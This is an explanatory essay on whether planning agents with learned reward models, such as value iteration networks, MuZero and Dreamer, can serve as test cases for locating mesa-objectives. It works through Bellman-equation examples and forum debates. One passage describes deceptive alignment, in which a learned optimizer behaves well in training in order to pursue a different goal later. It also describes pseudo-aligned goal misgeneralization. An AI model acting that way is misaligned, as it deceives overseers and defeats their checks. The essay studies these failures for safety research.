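# Planning agents with learned reward models as transparent stand-ins for mesa-optimizers

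## Planning agents, learned rewards and mesa-optimizers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Some of these agents choose actions using a planner written by people and a reward model or value model produced by training. The planner compares possible courses of action by their predicted results and favours the best. The reward or value model is a neural network that estimates how good those results are. The main examples are value iteration networks, which plan routes over a map; MuZero, which plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games; and the Dreamer family, whose third version learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft.

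AI safety researchers worry that a network trained on one objective may end up pursuing another. This is hard to check in an ordinary network, because nobody knows where an objective would be represented, or whether there is one. In a planning agent with a learned reward model, the experimenter knows the environment's reward and can read the agent's estimate of it from a known part of the network. Comparing the two might serve as practice for the harder job of finding goals in networks that nobody designed to have them.

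### Rewards, values and the Bellman equation

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

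Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through an example small enough to solve by hand. An agent can move up or down in a column of five cells. The top and bottom cells are exits, and the episode ends when the agent enters either one. The three cells between them are labeled A, B and C, from top to bottom. The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering the bottom exit and 0 for every other move.

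The discounted return is the sum of the rewards from now on, with each one shrunk by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in A and walks straight down gets its reward on the third move, so its return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. The return is 0.9 from B and 1 from C. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting there and following that policy, so these three numbers are the values of A, B and C for an agent that always goes down.

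The discount factor γ changes which behavior is best. At γ = 0, only the next reward matters, and an agent in A or B has no reason to prefer either direction. At γ = 1, an agent in B does equally well going up or down, since it can turn around later. At γ = 0.9, the short route is better.

Nobody has to trace whole routes to find values. The value of a state equals the reward of the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. For the best possible policy this gives the Bellman optimality equation:

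V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. For cell B, going up is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 and going down is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so V(B) = 0.9. Value iteration turns the equation into an algorithm: set every value to zero, compute the right-hand side for every state, put the results in place of the old values, and repeat. In the column, the first sweep gives C its value of 1, the second gives B 0.9 and the third gives A 0.81. After that nothing changes. In larger problems each sweep shrinks the worst error by at least the factor γ, so the values converge. The algorithm is indifferent to what the reward stands for. Give it a different R and it returns a different policy, just as competently.

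### World models and planners

Value iteration needs the transition probabilities p and the reward function R, and an agent in an unfamiliar environment has neither. A model-free agent adjusts its policy or value estimates directly from experience. A model-based agent trains a world model to predict how states change when it acts, and usually a reward predictor as well. It then uses these predictions to plan. If the raw input is something like a video frame, the agent first converts it into a latent state, a vector that represents the situation.

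Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two styles of planning by when it happens. In decision-time planning, the agent runs its model forward from the current state, estimates what each option would lead to, picks one action, and usually discards the estimates. In background planning, the agent uses simulated experience from its model to improve a stored value estimate, which it looks up when it needs to act. Murphy puts MuZero in the first group because it runs a tree search before each move, and Dreamer in the second because it trains a policy on imagined sequences of events. Some researchers count only the first kind as planning. For example, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explicitly excludes background planning from its working definition.

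If an agent plans at decision time, changing its learned reward can change its next action. A pure background planner uses the learned reward only to train its policy, so editing the reward model after training doesn't affect the agent's behavior unless training resumes.

The column of cells shows how a learned reward can mislead a planner that searches correctly. Suppose a gate blocks the top exit throughout training, so the reward model has no data on that exit's reward and happens to predict 2. The gate is then opened, and the agent starts in C, one step from the exit with reward 1. A decision-time planner with γ = 0.9 compares 1 for going down with 0.9² × 2 = 1.62 for the longer walk up, and sends the agent up. The error is in the predicted reward for the top exit, which training never tested.

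### Mesa-optimizers and their objectives

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the vocabulary for the general version of this worry. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, policies) for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. The definition depends on the system's mechanism, not its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it runs no search, so the optimizer is the person who designed the cap and not the cap itself.

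Training a network is optimization in this sense, since the learning algorithm searches through possible settings of the weights. Hubinger and colleagues call that algorithm the base optimizer. The criterion it uses to select weights is the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. If the trained network itself runs a search, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses in that search is the mesa-objective. The prefix "mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta". "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole trained network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

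Programmers choose the base objective, while training produces the mesa-objective indirectly. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* explains that the base optimizer selects weights by how well the resulting policy scores on the base objective, and that the mesa-objective that produced the policy is not part of the score. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introduction to the field, concludes that the two objectives have to agree only on the training data.

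Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the gap with an agent that learns to get through mazes. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score in those mazes, so training does not favor either objective. Suppose the agent then faces mazes with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors. They call it robustly aligned if it reliably goes to the blue doors, and pseudo-aligned if it reliably goes to the red objects, since its objective then matches the base objective only on the training data. It might also navigate badly and reach neither. They worry about the pseudo-aligned agent because it still navigates well but pursues the wrong objective. Researchers later named this kind of failure goal misgeneralization.

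An agent's behavioral objective is what its actions appear to pursue. Hubinger and colleagues define it as the objective that would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a reward function from behavior. Everything has a behavioral objective in this thin sense, even the bottle cap, whose objective is just to behave as it does. In the training mazes, the agent's behavior is equally consistent with pursuing doors and pursuing redness. The mesa-objective is whichever of them the network's search uses, and an observer who sees only those mazes cannot tell which it is.

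Inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, while outer alignment concerns the gap between what the programmers intend and the base objective they wrote down. The scheme assumes that an agent that searches has a coherent objective. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to be true, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

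### Four things that pass for the goal

"The goal" of a planning agent can mean at least four things, and arguments about these agents go wrong when people mix up the meanings.

The designer's intention is what somebody wanted the agent to do. It is in a person's head or in a specification, and no part of the training process has access to it. The environment reward is the number that the environment returns after each step. The designers set it, and the experimenter can look it up, but it may serve the intention badly. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent with an added reward for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. An agent like that could have learned its environment reward perfectly. In that case, the fault would be in how people designed the reward, not in what the agent learned.

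The learned reward is the agent's own estimate of the reward for a single step, computed by a trained part of the network. Alver and Precup helpfully use separate symbols for the environment's reward function and the model's. Training data keeps the two functions close in situations the agent has encountered. In other situations, such as the gated exit, their agreement depends only on how the network generalizes.

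The learned value is the agent's estimate of the discounted sum of all future rewards from a state. It is the hardest of the four to interpret because it combines the reward, the discount factor, the agent's own later choices and predictions about how the world changes. For example, a value of 0.81 for cell A fits a reward of 1 at the bottom exit, three moves away, and equally well a reward of 0.81 at the top exit, one move away. The doctoral thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that practitioners who train neural networks by reinforcement learning often set the discount factor γ below 1 to make training more stable, even when the task itself involves no discounting. Because of this choice, even an exact learned value will differ from the undiscounted score.

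In these terms, inner alignment concerns whether the objective the agent uses in its search matches the environment reward. That objective may draw on the learned reward, the learned value or both, depending on the architecture.

### Why a known answer is valuable

The only way to score a method that reports a trained network's inner objective is to run it on a network whose objective is already known. A plausible report is weak evidence, because interpretability methods easily produce plausible reports. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper describes a similar result from running 300 film-review sentences through a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity, could still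 predict to some degree whether a review was favourable, although the network had learned nothing. The paper also collects similar failures of sparse autoencoders and causal methods. Comparison with a randomized network catches some of these errors, but the paper calls that a low bar, and the comparison cannot identify the right account among several that all beat chance.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of networks, finds that the field has no widely accepted benchmarks and suggests toy models with known mechanisms as one way to build them. It leaves open whether there is an objectively correct explanation of a mechanism.

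One response is to plant a known decision rule in a model. *Pando* (2026) draws a rule at random, trains a language model to follow it, and checks whether interpretability tools help an investigator predict the model's decisions on new inputs. The ground truth is exact, but the setup is less realistic, and how much that matters is unsettled. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares models that display the same planted quirk equally often and finds that the training objective still substantially affects how well the tools can read the quirk. A good score may therefore reflect how the quirk was planted. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that a model with a planted quirk should keep its general abilities and show no obvious artificial traces, and finds that earlier studies often did not report on either.

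The opposite approach is to let training shape a network freely, then work out its objective by hand. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, did this for a network with no built-in planner that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They inspected all 96 channels of its internal state and found 59 that hold planned moves. Wiping the stored contents of those channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, against 10.5% for the other 37. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer whose internal value differs from its training reward. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the values in the planning channels do not reflect the length of a plan. The network tends to take short routes only because short plans link up first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. The work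 is impressive, but it took a detailed study of one small network to establish one harmless discrepancy, and 21 channels remain unexplained.

An agent with a separate planner and reward model looks like an easier middle course. Its reward is learned through ordinary training rather than planted, and the experimenter knows which part of the network computes it. If the maze agent were built this way, a researcher could test whether it had learned "door" or "red" by presenting a blue door and a red object that is not a door, then reading off the predicted reward for reaching each. The researcher could then apply a method meant to find objectives to the same agent, without specifying where the reward model is, and compare the result with those predictions.

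This convenience has three limits. First, the reward the agent learned may differ from the environment reward it trained on, so the environment reward is only a reference point. Second, a predicted reward is only a number, and finding which feature of the scene produced it takes further experiments. Third, people built the search into the agent. Hubinger and colleagues describe TreeQN, an early agent with a tree search built into its network, as "an optimizer by design", and researchers disagree about whether such an agent is a mesa-optimizer or only resembles one.

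## Arguments about whether a built-in planner can stand in for a learned one

The dispute over agents like TreeQN is about whether studying hand-written search can reveal anything about search that training produces. Most of the dispute took place in the 2019 paper that introduced mesa-optimizers, and in threads on the AI Alignment Forum and related websites where readers debated the paper with its authors.

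### The case for built-in planners

TreeQN learns a Q-function, which estimates the return from taking each available action in the current state. The standard agent of this type, the deep Q-network (DQN), computes these estimates with generic layers, while TreeQN uses a tree search over predicted latent states. In a footnote, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* gives TreeQN as a concrete example of what an optimizing network might look like, and adds that a DQN with a flexible enough network might learn a similar algorithm without anyone building it in. The footnote makes much the same point about Universal Planning Networks, whose built-in optimizer is gradient descent. Other researchers had shown that recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, can learn optimization algorithms, so training could perhaps produce such an agent,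 including its optimizer.

A built-in planner shows what a learned one could compute, but not that training would ever produce it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a search algorithm may be hard to reach by gradient descent, which improves a network in small steps, because a large part of the algorithm may have to be in place before any of it helps.

Their more practical passage on hard-coded optimization considers systems in which people write the search and the network supplies only the objective. They hope that a network with a planner attached will have less need to learn its own. They also hope that programmers can train the objective directly, for example by fitting a model to the base objective and giving its predictions to a powerful search algorithm.

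In the forum discussion, one reader suggested value iteration networks as another example of trained optimizers worth studying. Another asked why the search had to be learned at all, since the danger seemed to come from the objective. Vlad Mikulik, a co-author of the paper, replied that the main benefit of hard-coding the search is access to the learned objective (*All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*). Programmers can push that objective toward a chosen goal or force it into a certain form. If the optimizer is learned too, nobody knows which weights of an enormous recurrent network represent the objective. Mikulik's argument assumes that the parts learn what their designers intended and that no further mesa-optimizer develops inside them. He also grants that the objective may still be very wrong in unfamiliar situations.

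The condition about further mesa-optimizers matters for a test case, because a second planner hidden in the network could have an objective that the reward model does not show. The hope that built-in search crowds out learned search is weaker than it looks. Hubinger and colleagues have a toy model of when training favors learned search. Training has P bits of optimization to spend across N task instances, each needing a completely different policy. Producing a network that does x bits of its own optimization on each instance costs f(x), and whatever remains goes into tuning the policy. Each instance therefore receives

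(P − f(x)) / N + x

If each extra bit of search by the network takes more training than the last, the best x is where one more bit takes N bits of training. More varied tasks therefore favor more search by the network. Adding a built-in planner that contributes h bits on every instance raises the total by h whatever x is, so the best x doesn't change. The planner would reduce the network's own search only if extra search became less useful as the agent got better. The formula doesn't include that assumption about the task, though it is plausible in many games.

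### The objection from human-written search

AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded MuZero, chooses its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, a human-written method that explores promising lines of play more deeply than others. One forum objection is that people don't normally call a human-made optimizer a mesa-optimizer. One of the 2019 paper's authors took the same position in reply to a reader, saying that the paper briefly discusses hard-coded systems but that they aren't mesa-optimizers. He worries about systems that also learn the optimization machinery and could use it for other purposes.

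*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* uses the term more loosely, calling a reward predictor combined with hard-coded search a mesa-optimizer. Its formal definition also requires only that a system search internally over options using an explicit objective, which TreeQN does. Calling these agents mesa-optimizers therefore doesn't settle whether they are useful. It is better to ask what a researcher loses when people write the search rather than having the model learn it.

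The most obvious drawback of studying a built-in planner is that it gives no evidence about when networks learn to search on their own. MuZero's planner is built in, so studying it would not show whether gradient descent would produce a planner in an ordinary network.

The code of a built-in planner also fixes how the objective enters the search. For example, it may take one predicted reward per step, always in the same place. A learned planner need not keep its objective in one place or have a quantity that corresponds to a single-step reward. Designers also choose how much a built-in planner searches. By contrast, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, reports that the Sokoban network that learned to plan unaided also learned to pace in circles before pushing boxes, which gives it more time to compute.

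These losses are serious for studying how to find a planner, but they matter less for studying how a learned objective goes wrong once a competent planner optimizes it.

### The objection from tangled heuristics

A different worry is that built-in planners are too tidy to stand in for learned ones. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a 2022 research training program, argues that the optimization inside ordinary networks will be "a messy stack of heuristics" with some search-like abilities. It gives the analogy of a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time for a deep search and relies on habits formed by years of slower analysis. The resulting move approximates an optimizer's output, although no optimizer ran in that second.

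The post argues that clean search is inefficient in a network that processes its input once, from the first layer to the last. Such a network cannot call the same module repeatedly, so it would need copies of the search procedure in many layers. If a network with n layers could run only n steps of tree search, it would probably do better with heuristics. Most tasks also don't need open-ended search. The post predicts that networks trained on small knapsack problems (choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit), mazes or chess will not rediscover the textbook algorithms. It also predicts that a language model will use different internal circuits for chess and Go, even though one tree search could in theory handle both.

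If this is right, skill at interpreting MuZero may transfer poorly. The post expresses doubt that even toy networks that learned chess by themselves would reveal much about how future models plan, and compares the project to studying how babies move their hands in order to learn how adults plot to take over the world. A built-in planner is even less like those future models than the toy networks are.

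The evidence is mixed. A commenter on *Clarifying mesa-optimization* cites experiments in which 12-layer transformers, the type of network used in language models, learned to infer a function from a few examples about as well as a small network fitted to those examples by 5,000 steps of gradient descent. In another experiment, a probe seemed to recover the weights of a linear model better from later layers than from earlier ones, as it would if the transformer were refining an estimate step by step. Participants in the discussion disagreed about whether this was good evidence of an iterative algorithm or an initial hypothesis. The post limits its argument to current architectures and says that more recurrence would require rethinking it. The Sokoban network is recurrent, and its investigators found plans, a transition model and something like a value function inside it. The objection is therefore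 strongest against using built-in planners as models of feed-forward networks.

In an exchange on Mikulik's page, Rohin Shah separates three versions of the worry. An agent might generalize badly in any way. It might generalize so that it makes sense to describe it as pursuing a goal other than the one it was trained on. Or it might contain an explicit search algorithm, an explicit world model and an explicit utility function, which scores outcomes. Shah thinks the 2019 paper leads most readers to focus on the third version, and he would rather they tested their solutions on agents that merely act as if they had a goal.

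A planner with a learned reward model is an almost pure example of an agent with an explicit objective, so a method that succeeds on it may depend on the objective having its own location in the network. Mikulik mostly accepts Shah's criticism. He cares about the claim that an agent's own goals generally differ from the reward, and he is happy to drop the claim that such agents are well described as optimizers. He also thinks the likely form of future objectives depends on where progress comes from. If it comes from elaborate architectures, with designated parts for search and other jobs, he expects more explicit objectives. If it comes from larger models and more computing power, he expects objectives represented roughly as humans represent theirs. On that view, the relevance of planning agents depends partly on how future systems will be built.

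In the same comments, Hubinger says that a bag of heuristics probably does not count as a mesa-optimizer unless the heuristics guide a planning process. MuZero's policy prior, the network's direct estimate of which moves are good, guides its search. The contrast between clean search and heuristics is therefore less sharp in real planning agents than in the chess analogy.

### The objection from module labels

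A tidy diagram of an agent's parts can mislead, and a forum exchange about model-based reinforcement learning debated whether researchers learn anything from names such as "world model" and "critic" (the part that estimates value). A defender of the approach argued that they do, because even if each part is a trillion uninterpretable numbers, the researcher knows where it sits in memory, what role it plays and how training updates it. Researchers don't have this information about the parts of ordinary language models, on this view.

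The critic in this exchange replied that the components might not contain what their names suggest. A policy network might develop its own specialized world model and some ability to plan. Value-related information might leak into the world model unless somebody prevents it. The policy might also pursue something other than what the value network scores highly. He advised ignoring the labels and looking at the architecture and the training method.

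The defender answered that he could rename the reward function "function #5829" and still explain, step by step, how the algorithm would behave. This answers only part of the objection. If the code sends a number from the reward model to the planner, that number affects the plan whatever the function is called. But the objective may not be encoded in that number alone. Suppose a maze agent's world model learns to predict that the agent gets stuck whenever it approaches a blue door. The planner will avoid blue doors even if the reward model rates them correctly. A researcher who inspected only the reward model would conclude that the agent had the right objective.

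The critic also described two ordinary failures that require no hidden planner. The value network may never learn to estimate returns well, or the policy may never learn to maximize the value network's output. Both are easy to confuse with a bad reward model if the only evidence is a poor score.

The learned network may also contain a planner of its own. In the AlphaGo discussion, someone asked how anyone could know that the network evaluating positions does not run its own search. The reply was that there is little incentive for this when a search is already attached, and that the network probably lacks the ability. The same person conceded that training a value network to predict the outcomes of games played with tree search would make internal search more likely. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* cites the 3055 Elo rating that AlphaGo Zero, a later version, achieved at Go without tree search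 as a sign that the network either simulates moves internally or has heuristics that approximate search, but the rating alone is not enough to determine which.

The label objection does not defeat the case for planning agents, but it requires more evidence than a box marked "reward". A researcher has to establish that the planner uses the box's output and that the agent's other parts do not introduce preferences of their own.

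### Does the internal objective predict behavior?

Tom Everitt, who studies how incentives arise from a given objective, questioned whether the distinction between mesa-objective and behavioral objective matters. He drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that it can be right to treat a system as an agent whenever doing so predicts its behavior. A tree behaves as if it wants sunlight, and a trained DQN behaves as if it wants a high score, although the DQN runs no search over future moves. Both descriptions are useful without any claim about how the system works internally.

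Everitt also doubted the obvious defense, that an internal objective predicts behavior better in unfamiliar situations. His counterexample was an agent, very like MuZero, that uses Monte Carlo tree search and a learned model of the environment to predict the return of different policies. Its mesa-objective is the expected return. Outside the training distribution, the model may stop making sense, and the agent's actions may then bear little relation to that objective. The behavioral description of the DQN, by contrast, keeps working as long as its Q-function generalizes.

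Mikulik offered a rebuttal, though he wasn't convinced it was right. He argued that any description of a system as an agent with an objective breaks down somewhere, and that saying the system looks as if it optimizes X gives no hint of where. If we instead say that it uses an internal evaluation of X to make decisions, we have reason to examine how that evaluation connects to the rest of the system. On this mechanistic view, we should expect that if the world model fails to generalize, we can no longer predict the system's behavior from its objective. He thought it unclear whether the purely behavioral view would lead us to expect any change.

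Two agents in the column of cells from the introduction, with its newly opened gate, illustrate the difference. One has the same faulty reward model as before, which predicts 2 for the top exit instead of 0. The other has the correct rewards, but its world model wrongly predicts that the open gate leads straight to the bottom exit. Both start in A, the top cell, with γ = 0.9, and expect a return of 0.81 from walking down. The agent with the faulty reward model expects 2 from going up, and the agent with the faulty world model expects 1, so both go up and receive no reward.

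The two agents' mistakes look the same from the outside, but the agents behave differently if they start in C, at the other end. The agent with the bad reward model still heads for the top, while the agent with the bad world model goes down because it expects 1 from going down and only 0.81 from going up. Someone who can read the two models could predict this difference in advance, but someone who can only observe behavior would have to think of the second test to find it.

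Everitt could fairly answer that the second test is also behavioral, and that behavioral tests alone would suffice if there were enough of them. They would in a column of three cells, but nobody can run every test in a large environment, and a description of the mechanism helps in choosing which to run. His objection does show that a learned reward that matches the environment reward perfectly doesn't guarantee good behavior, because the planner also acts on the world model. A benchmark has to take this into account.

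Mikulik also noted that the DQN picks the action with the highest Q-value, which is a rudimentary kind of optimization, and that training selects the Q-function for predicting returns accurately rather than for obtaining high returns. A method such as PPO, which adjusts a policy directly toward higher return, gives no such reason to expect an explicit objective. Everitt conceded that PPO would have been the better example. Mikulik said he was confused about the DQN's status and suggested an experiment comparing how coherent the preferences of DQN and PPO agents are.

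### Structure, origin and divergence

A planning agent might resemble a mesa-optimizer in its structure, in its origin, or in how its objective diverges from the base objective. People who argue about whether it is one often mean different resemblances. Value iteration networks, MuZero and Dreamer differ in how closely they resemble a mesa-optimizer in these respects.

Value iteration networks are structurally closest to a mesa-optimizer, because the planning takes place inside the network, between trained layers. MuZero's networks instead sit inside a search program that calls them repeatedly. MuZero still meets the definition of a mesa-optimizer if the whole agent counts as the system, although people dispute whether even AlphaZero, its close relative, optimizes reward. Dreamer fits worst, because its trained policy picks actions without any built-in search. Relative to the policy, Dreamer's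 learned reward resembles a base objective more than a mesa-objective. The policy could misgeneralize from the learned reward just as the reward model can misgeneralize from the environment reward. If the policy network has its own objective, that objective is as hard to locate as one in any other network.

The search in MuZero, Dreamer and value iteration networks is built in, whereas a mesa-optimizer's search arises through training. How closely the origin of their objectives resembles that of a mesa-objective depends largely on the training method. MuZero and Dreamer train their reward models to predict the rewards that the environment returned. When a value iteration network learns from the quality of its actions, its reward map has no such target. Training changes the map in whatever way improves the planner's actions, which is much closer to how a mesa-objective arises.

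In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button during training always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The base objective concerns only the lamp. An agent that maximizes button presses behaves identically to one that maximizes lamp light, so selecting agents by their output cannot separate the two objectives. The timing of the reward does separate them, because it arrives ten seconds after the press. A model trained to predict each step's reward therefore has to associate the reward with the lamp, while a reward map trained only through actions could associate it with the button. A learned value makes the objectives harder to distinguish again, since it should rise as soon as the agent presses the button.

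Training directly on reward does not help with the red doors, because the reward data is consistent with both "door" and "red". Hubinger and colleagues therefore say that a learned model of the base objective remains underdetermined off the training distribution, even if it avoids some other causes of misalignment. The strongest reason to use all three agents as test cases is that each can acquire an objective that fits its training and fails elsewhere, whether its planner is built in or learned.

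Divergence can take other forms. The paper calls an agent approximately aligned if its objective differs from the base objective only because the network cannot represent the base objective exactly, and any of the three agents could have this fault. It calls an agent suboptimality aligned if it behaves well only because of a defect in its reasoning, like a cleaning robot that wants to minimize the amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that the dirt it collects is destroyed. With a better world model, the robot would stop cleaning. A value iteration network could have a mild version of this problem, because training its transitions and reward map together on actions allows errors in one to compensate for errors in the other. The separate training signal for reward in MuZero and Dreamer makes this harder, though errors in their other parts can still compensate for one another.

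The most worrying form of misalignment in the paper is deceptive alignment, in which a capable mesa-optimizer behaves well during training because doing so helps it pursue a different objective later. This would require an agent to represent its own training and have an objective that depends on what happens afterward. A planner whose world model covers only a maze, a Go board or a Minecraft landscape has no evident way to do either, so its good behavior in tests is not evidence that a more capable learned optimizer would be honest.

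## How value iteration networks learn a reward map

A value iteration network (VIN) is a neural network with a route planner built into its middle layers. *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) introduced it for agents that have to cross maps they have never seen. The design relies on the fact that one sweep of value iteration over a grid is the same arithmetic as one layer of a convolutional network, the standard kind of network for processing images. Gradient descent can therefore train the rewards the planner uses along with the rest of the network.

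### From picture to move

In the main experiment, the agent receives its position and a picture of the grid that marks the obstacles and the goal. A small convolutional network takes the picture as input and assigns a number to each cell. These numbers form the reward map, the VIN's learned reward.

The planner then works out how good each action would be in each cell. Ishida and Henriques (2021), in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, write this step in a form equivalent to

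Qₖ(s, a) = Σ [ wᴿ(a, d) R(s + d) + wⱽ(a, d) Vₖ₋₁(s + d) ]

Vₖ(s) = max over a of Qₖ(s, a)

Here s is a cell, k counts the repetitions, and the sum runs over the offsets d to the cell itself and its eight neighbours. R is the reward map, and V is the value map, which starts at zero. Each action has two filters (small grids of weights), wᴿ for the rewards around the cell and wⱽ for the values. The filters replace the transition probabilities and the discount factor of the Bellman equation. For a move to the right, the textbook weights would be 1 on the reward of the right-hand neighbour, γ on its value, and 0 everywhere else. A VIN instead learns its weights, with no constraint that they behave like probabilities.

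The network forms a new value map from the highest action value in each cell, feeds that map back in, and repeats the step K times with the same weights. Information about the goal spreads one cell per repetition, so larger maps need a larger K.

An attention step then selects only the action values for the agent's current cell. A final layer converts them into probabilities for the eight possible moves. This experiment's planner has ten action channels, so no channel has a fixed meaning such as "north", and the final layer has to learn how the channels relate to real moves.

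For training, Tamar and colleagues generated 5,000 random grids and computed seven shortest paths in each. At every step of a path, the training procedure compares the network's move probabilities with the path's next move. It passes the error back through the final layer and the K repetitions to the network that produces the reward map. The procedure doesn't specify what number each cell of that map should hold.

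They also trained some VINs by reinforcement learning, with an environment reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for any other move. This reward determines which moves training reinforces, but training still never compares the reward map with it. They note that the planner's rewards and transitions are "not necessarily the true rewards and transitions" of the task.

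### A corridor worked by hand

Suppose a corridor has four cells, with the goal at the right-hand end and the reward map (0, 0, 0, 1). The agent can move left or right. The filters have textbook weights with γ = 0.9, so a move's value is the reward of the cell it enters plus 0.9 times that cell's value. Everything beyond the ends of the corridor counts as zero, a convention called zero padding.

| Repetition | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 (goal) |
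|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1.81 | 0.9 |

In the first repetition, only cell 3 has a move that enters the goal. In the second, cells 2 and 4 each gain 0.9 × 1 because they can step into cell 3. In the third, cell 1 also gains value, and cell 3 rises to 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81. The best move from cells 1, 2 and 3 is now correctly to the right.

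The values are wrong if the episode ends at the goal. Cell 3 should be worth 1, but the planner doesn't model the ending, so it also counts the reward from stepping back and entering the goal again. More repetitions make this worse, and the values settle near (4.26, 4.74, 5.26, 4.74). The moves stay correct throughout, so training on moves alone does little to correct the error.

The highest value is also in cell 3, next to the goal. If the reward filter used the agent's current cell instead of the one it enters, the same reward map would produce (0, 0.81, 0.9, 1.81) after three repetitions, with the peak on the goal. Interpreting either map therefore requires knowing the filters.

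### Why the goal can hold the lowest number

If the reward map becomes (0, 0, 0, −1) and the reward filter's weight changes from 1 to −1, while the value filter stays the same, entering the goal still contributes (−1) × (−1) = 1. The action values at each repetition are the same as before, and so are the moves, but the goal cell now has the lowest number on the map.

The same reversal works in any VIN that has separate filters for rewards and values and whose reward network can output both positive and negative numbers. The original design has separate filters because the value map enters the convolution as an extra channel with its own weights. Training cannot favor either version, since both make the same errors on all data. If the starting weights are drawn at random from a distribution symmetric about zero, as is common, the two versions are equally likely.

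The two VINs behave identically on every possible map, and neither has the wrong objective, but a researcher looking at the learned reward map might wrongly conclude that the agent avoids the goal. In contrast, the maze agent that learned "red" instead of "door" does have the wrong objective, and its mistake shows up as soon as the doors are blue.

Applying the filter to the map before interpreting it solves this problem. For each cell and action, the sum of wᴿ(a, d) R(s + d) is the amount the planner adds for that move, and in the corridor it is 1 for entering the goal in both versions. The sum also doesn't depend on how scale is divided between the map and the filter, since doubling one and halving the other leaves it unchanged. The result still isn't unique, because different sums can lead to the same best moves, for example through potential shaping. The agent's behavior also depends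 on the final layer, which takes the planner's action channels as input.

### What the original networks learned

Tamar and colleagues compared VINs with two kinds of network without a built-in planner. The table shows the share of trips on unseen grids that reached the goal without hitting an obstacle.

| Grid | Repetitions (K) | VIN | Convolutional network | Fully convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
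| 8 × 8 | 10 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16 × 16 | 20 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28 × 28 | 36 | 97.0% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

On the largest grids, the fully convolutional network predicted single moves slightly better than the VIN, with an error of 0.09 against 0.11, but it failed on about eight times as many trips. The researchers think this is because the VIN's errors fall on less important parts of the route. Reusing the same weights in every repetition also helped. When the researchers let each repetition learn its own weights, success on 16 × 16 grids fell from 99.3% to 95.6%, and with a fifth of the training data it fell from 98.2% to 91.9%. When the networks were trained by reinforcement learning instead of on example paths, the VIN reached the goal on 82.5% of 16 × 16 test maps and the convolutional network on 33.1%.

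The paper's published reward map comes from the grid task. It is very negative at obstacles, very positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else. The value map peaks at the goal and slopes toward it around the obstacles. A person might well write a similar reward function for this task, and the network learned this one from moves alone. This is the paper's best evidence that such a map can be legible. But the picture covers only one sample grid and omits the filters applied to the map, so it cannot show how often training produces a map like this.

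A test on images of Mars shows how much a reward network can learn from example moves. The VIN received grayscale orbital images and had to plan routes that avoided slopes of 10 degrees or more, without elevation data or obstacle labels. It succeeded on 84.8% of trips, compared with 90.3% for a planner that used a separate obstacle detector trained on the true labels. The VIN had therefore learned from example routes most of what the detector learned from labels about which terrain to avoid.

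In the grid experiments, all the agent's information about the goal and the obstacles passes through the reward map. But for a task of finding a Wikipedia page by following links, Tamar and colleagues added the planner's output to that of a policy that reads the pages directly, so the reward map accounts for only part of each choice. They also built a hierarchical VIN, which plans on a coarse copy of the map and feeds the resulting values to the fine-grained planner as an additional reward channel. The fine-grained planner's "reward" therefore includes estimates of long-run value. The hierarchical VIN did slightly better on 28 × 28 grids, at 98.1%.

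### Walls stored as penalties

The original VIN applies the same filters in every cell, so they cannot represent that a wall blocks movement. Instead, the reward map has to discourage the agent from entering the wall, so part of what looks like the agent's objective is knowledge about how the world works.

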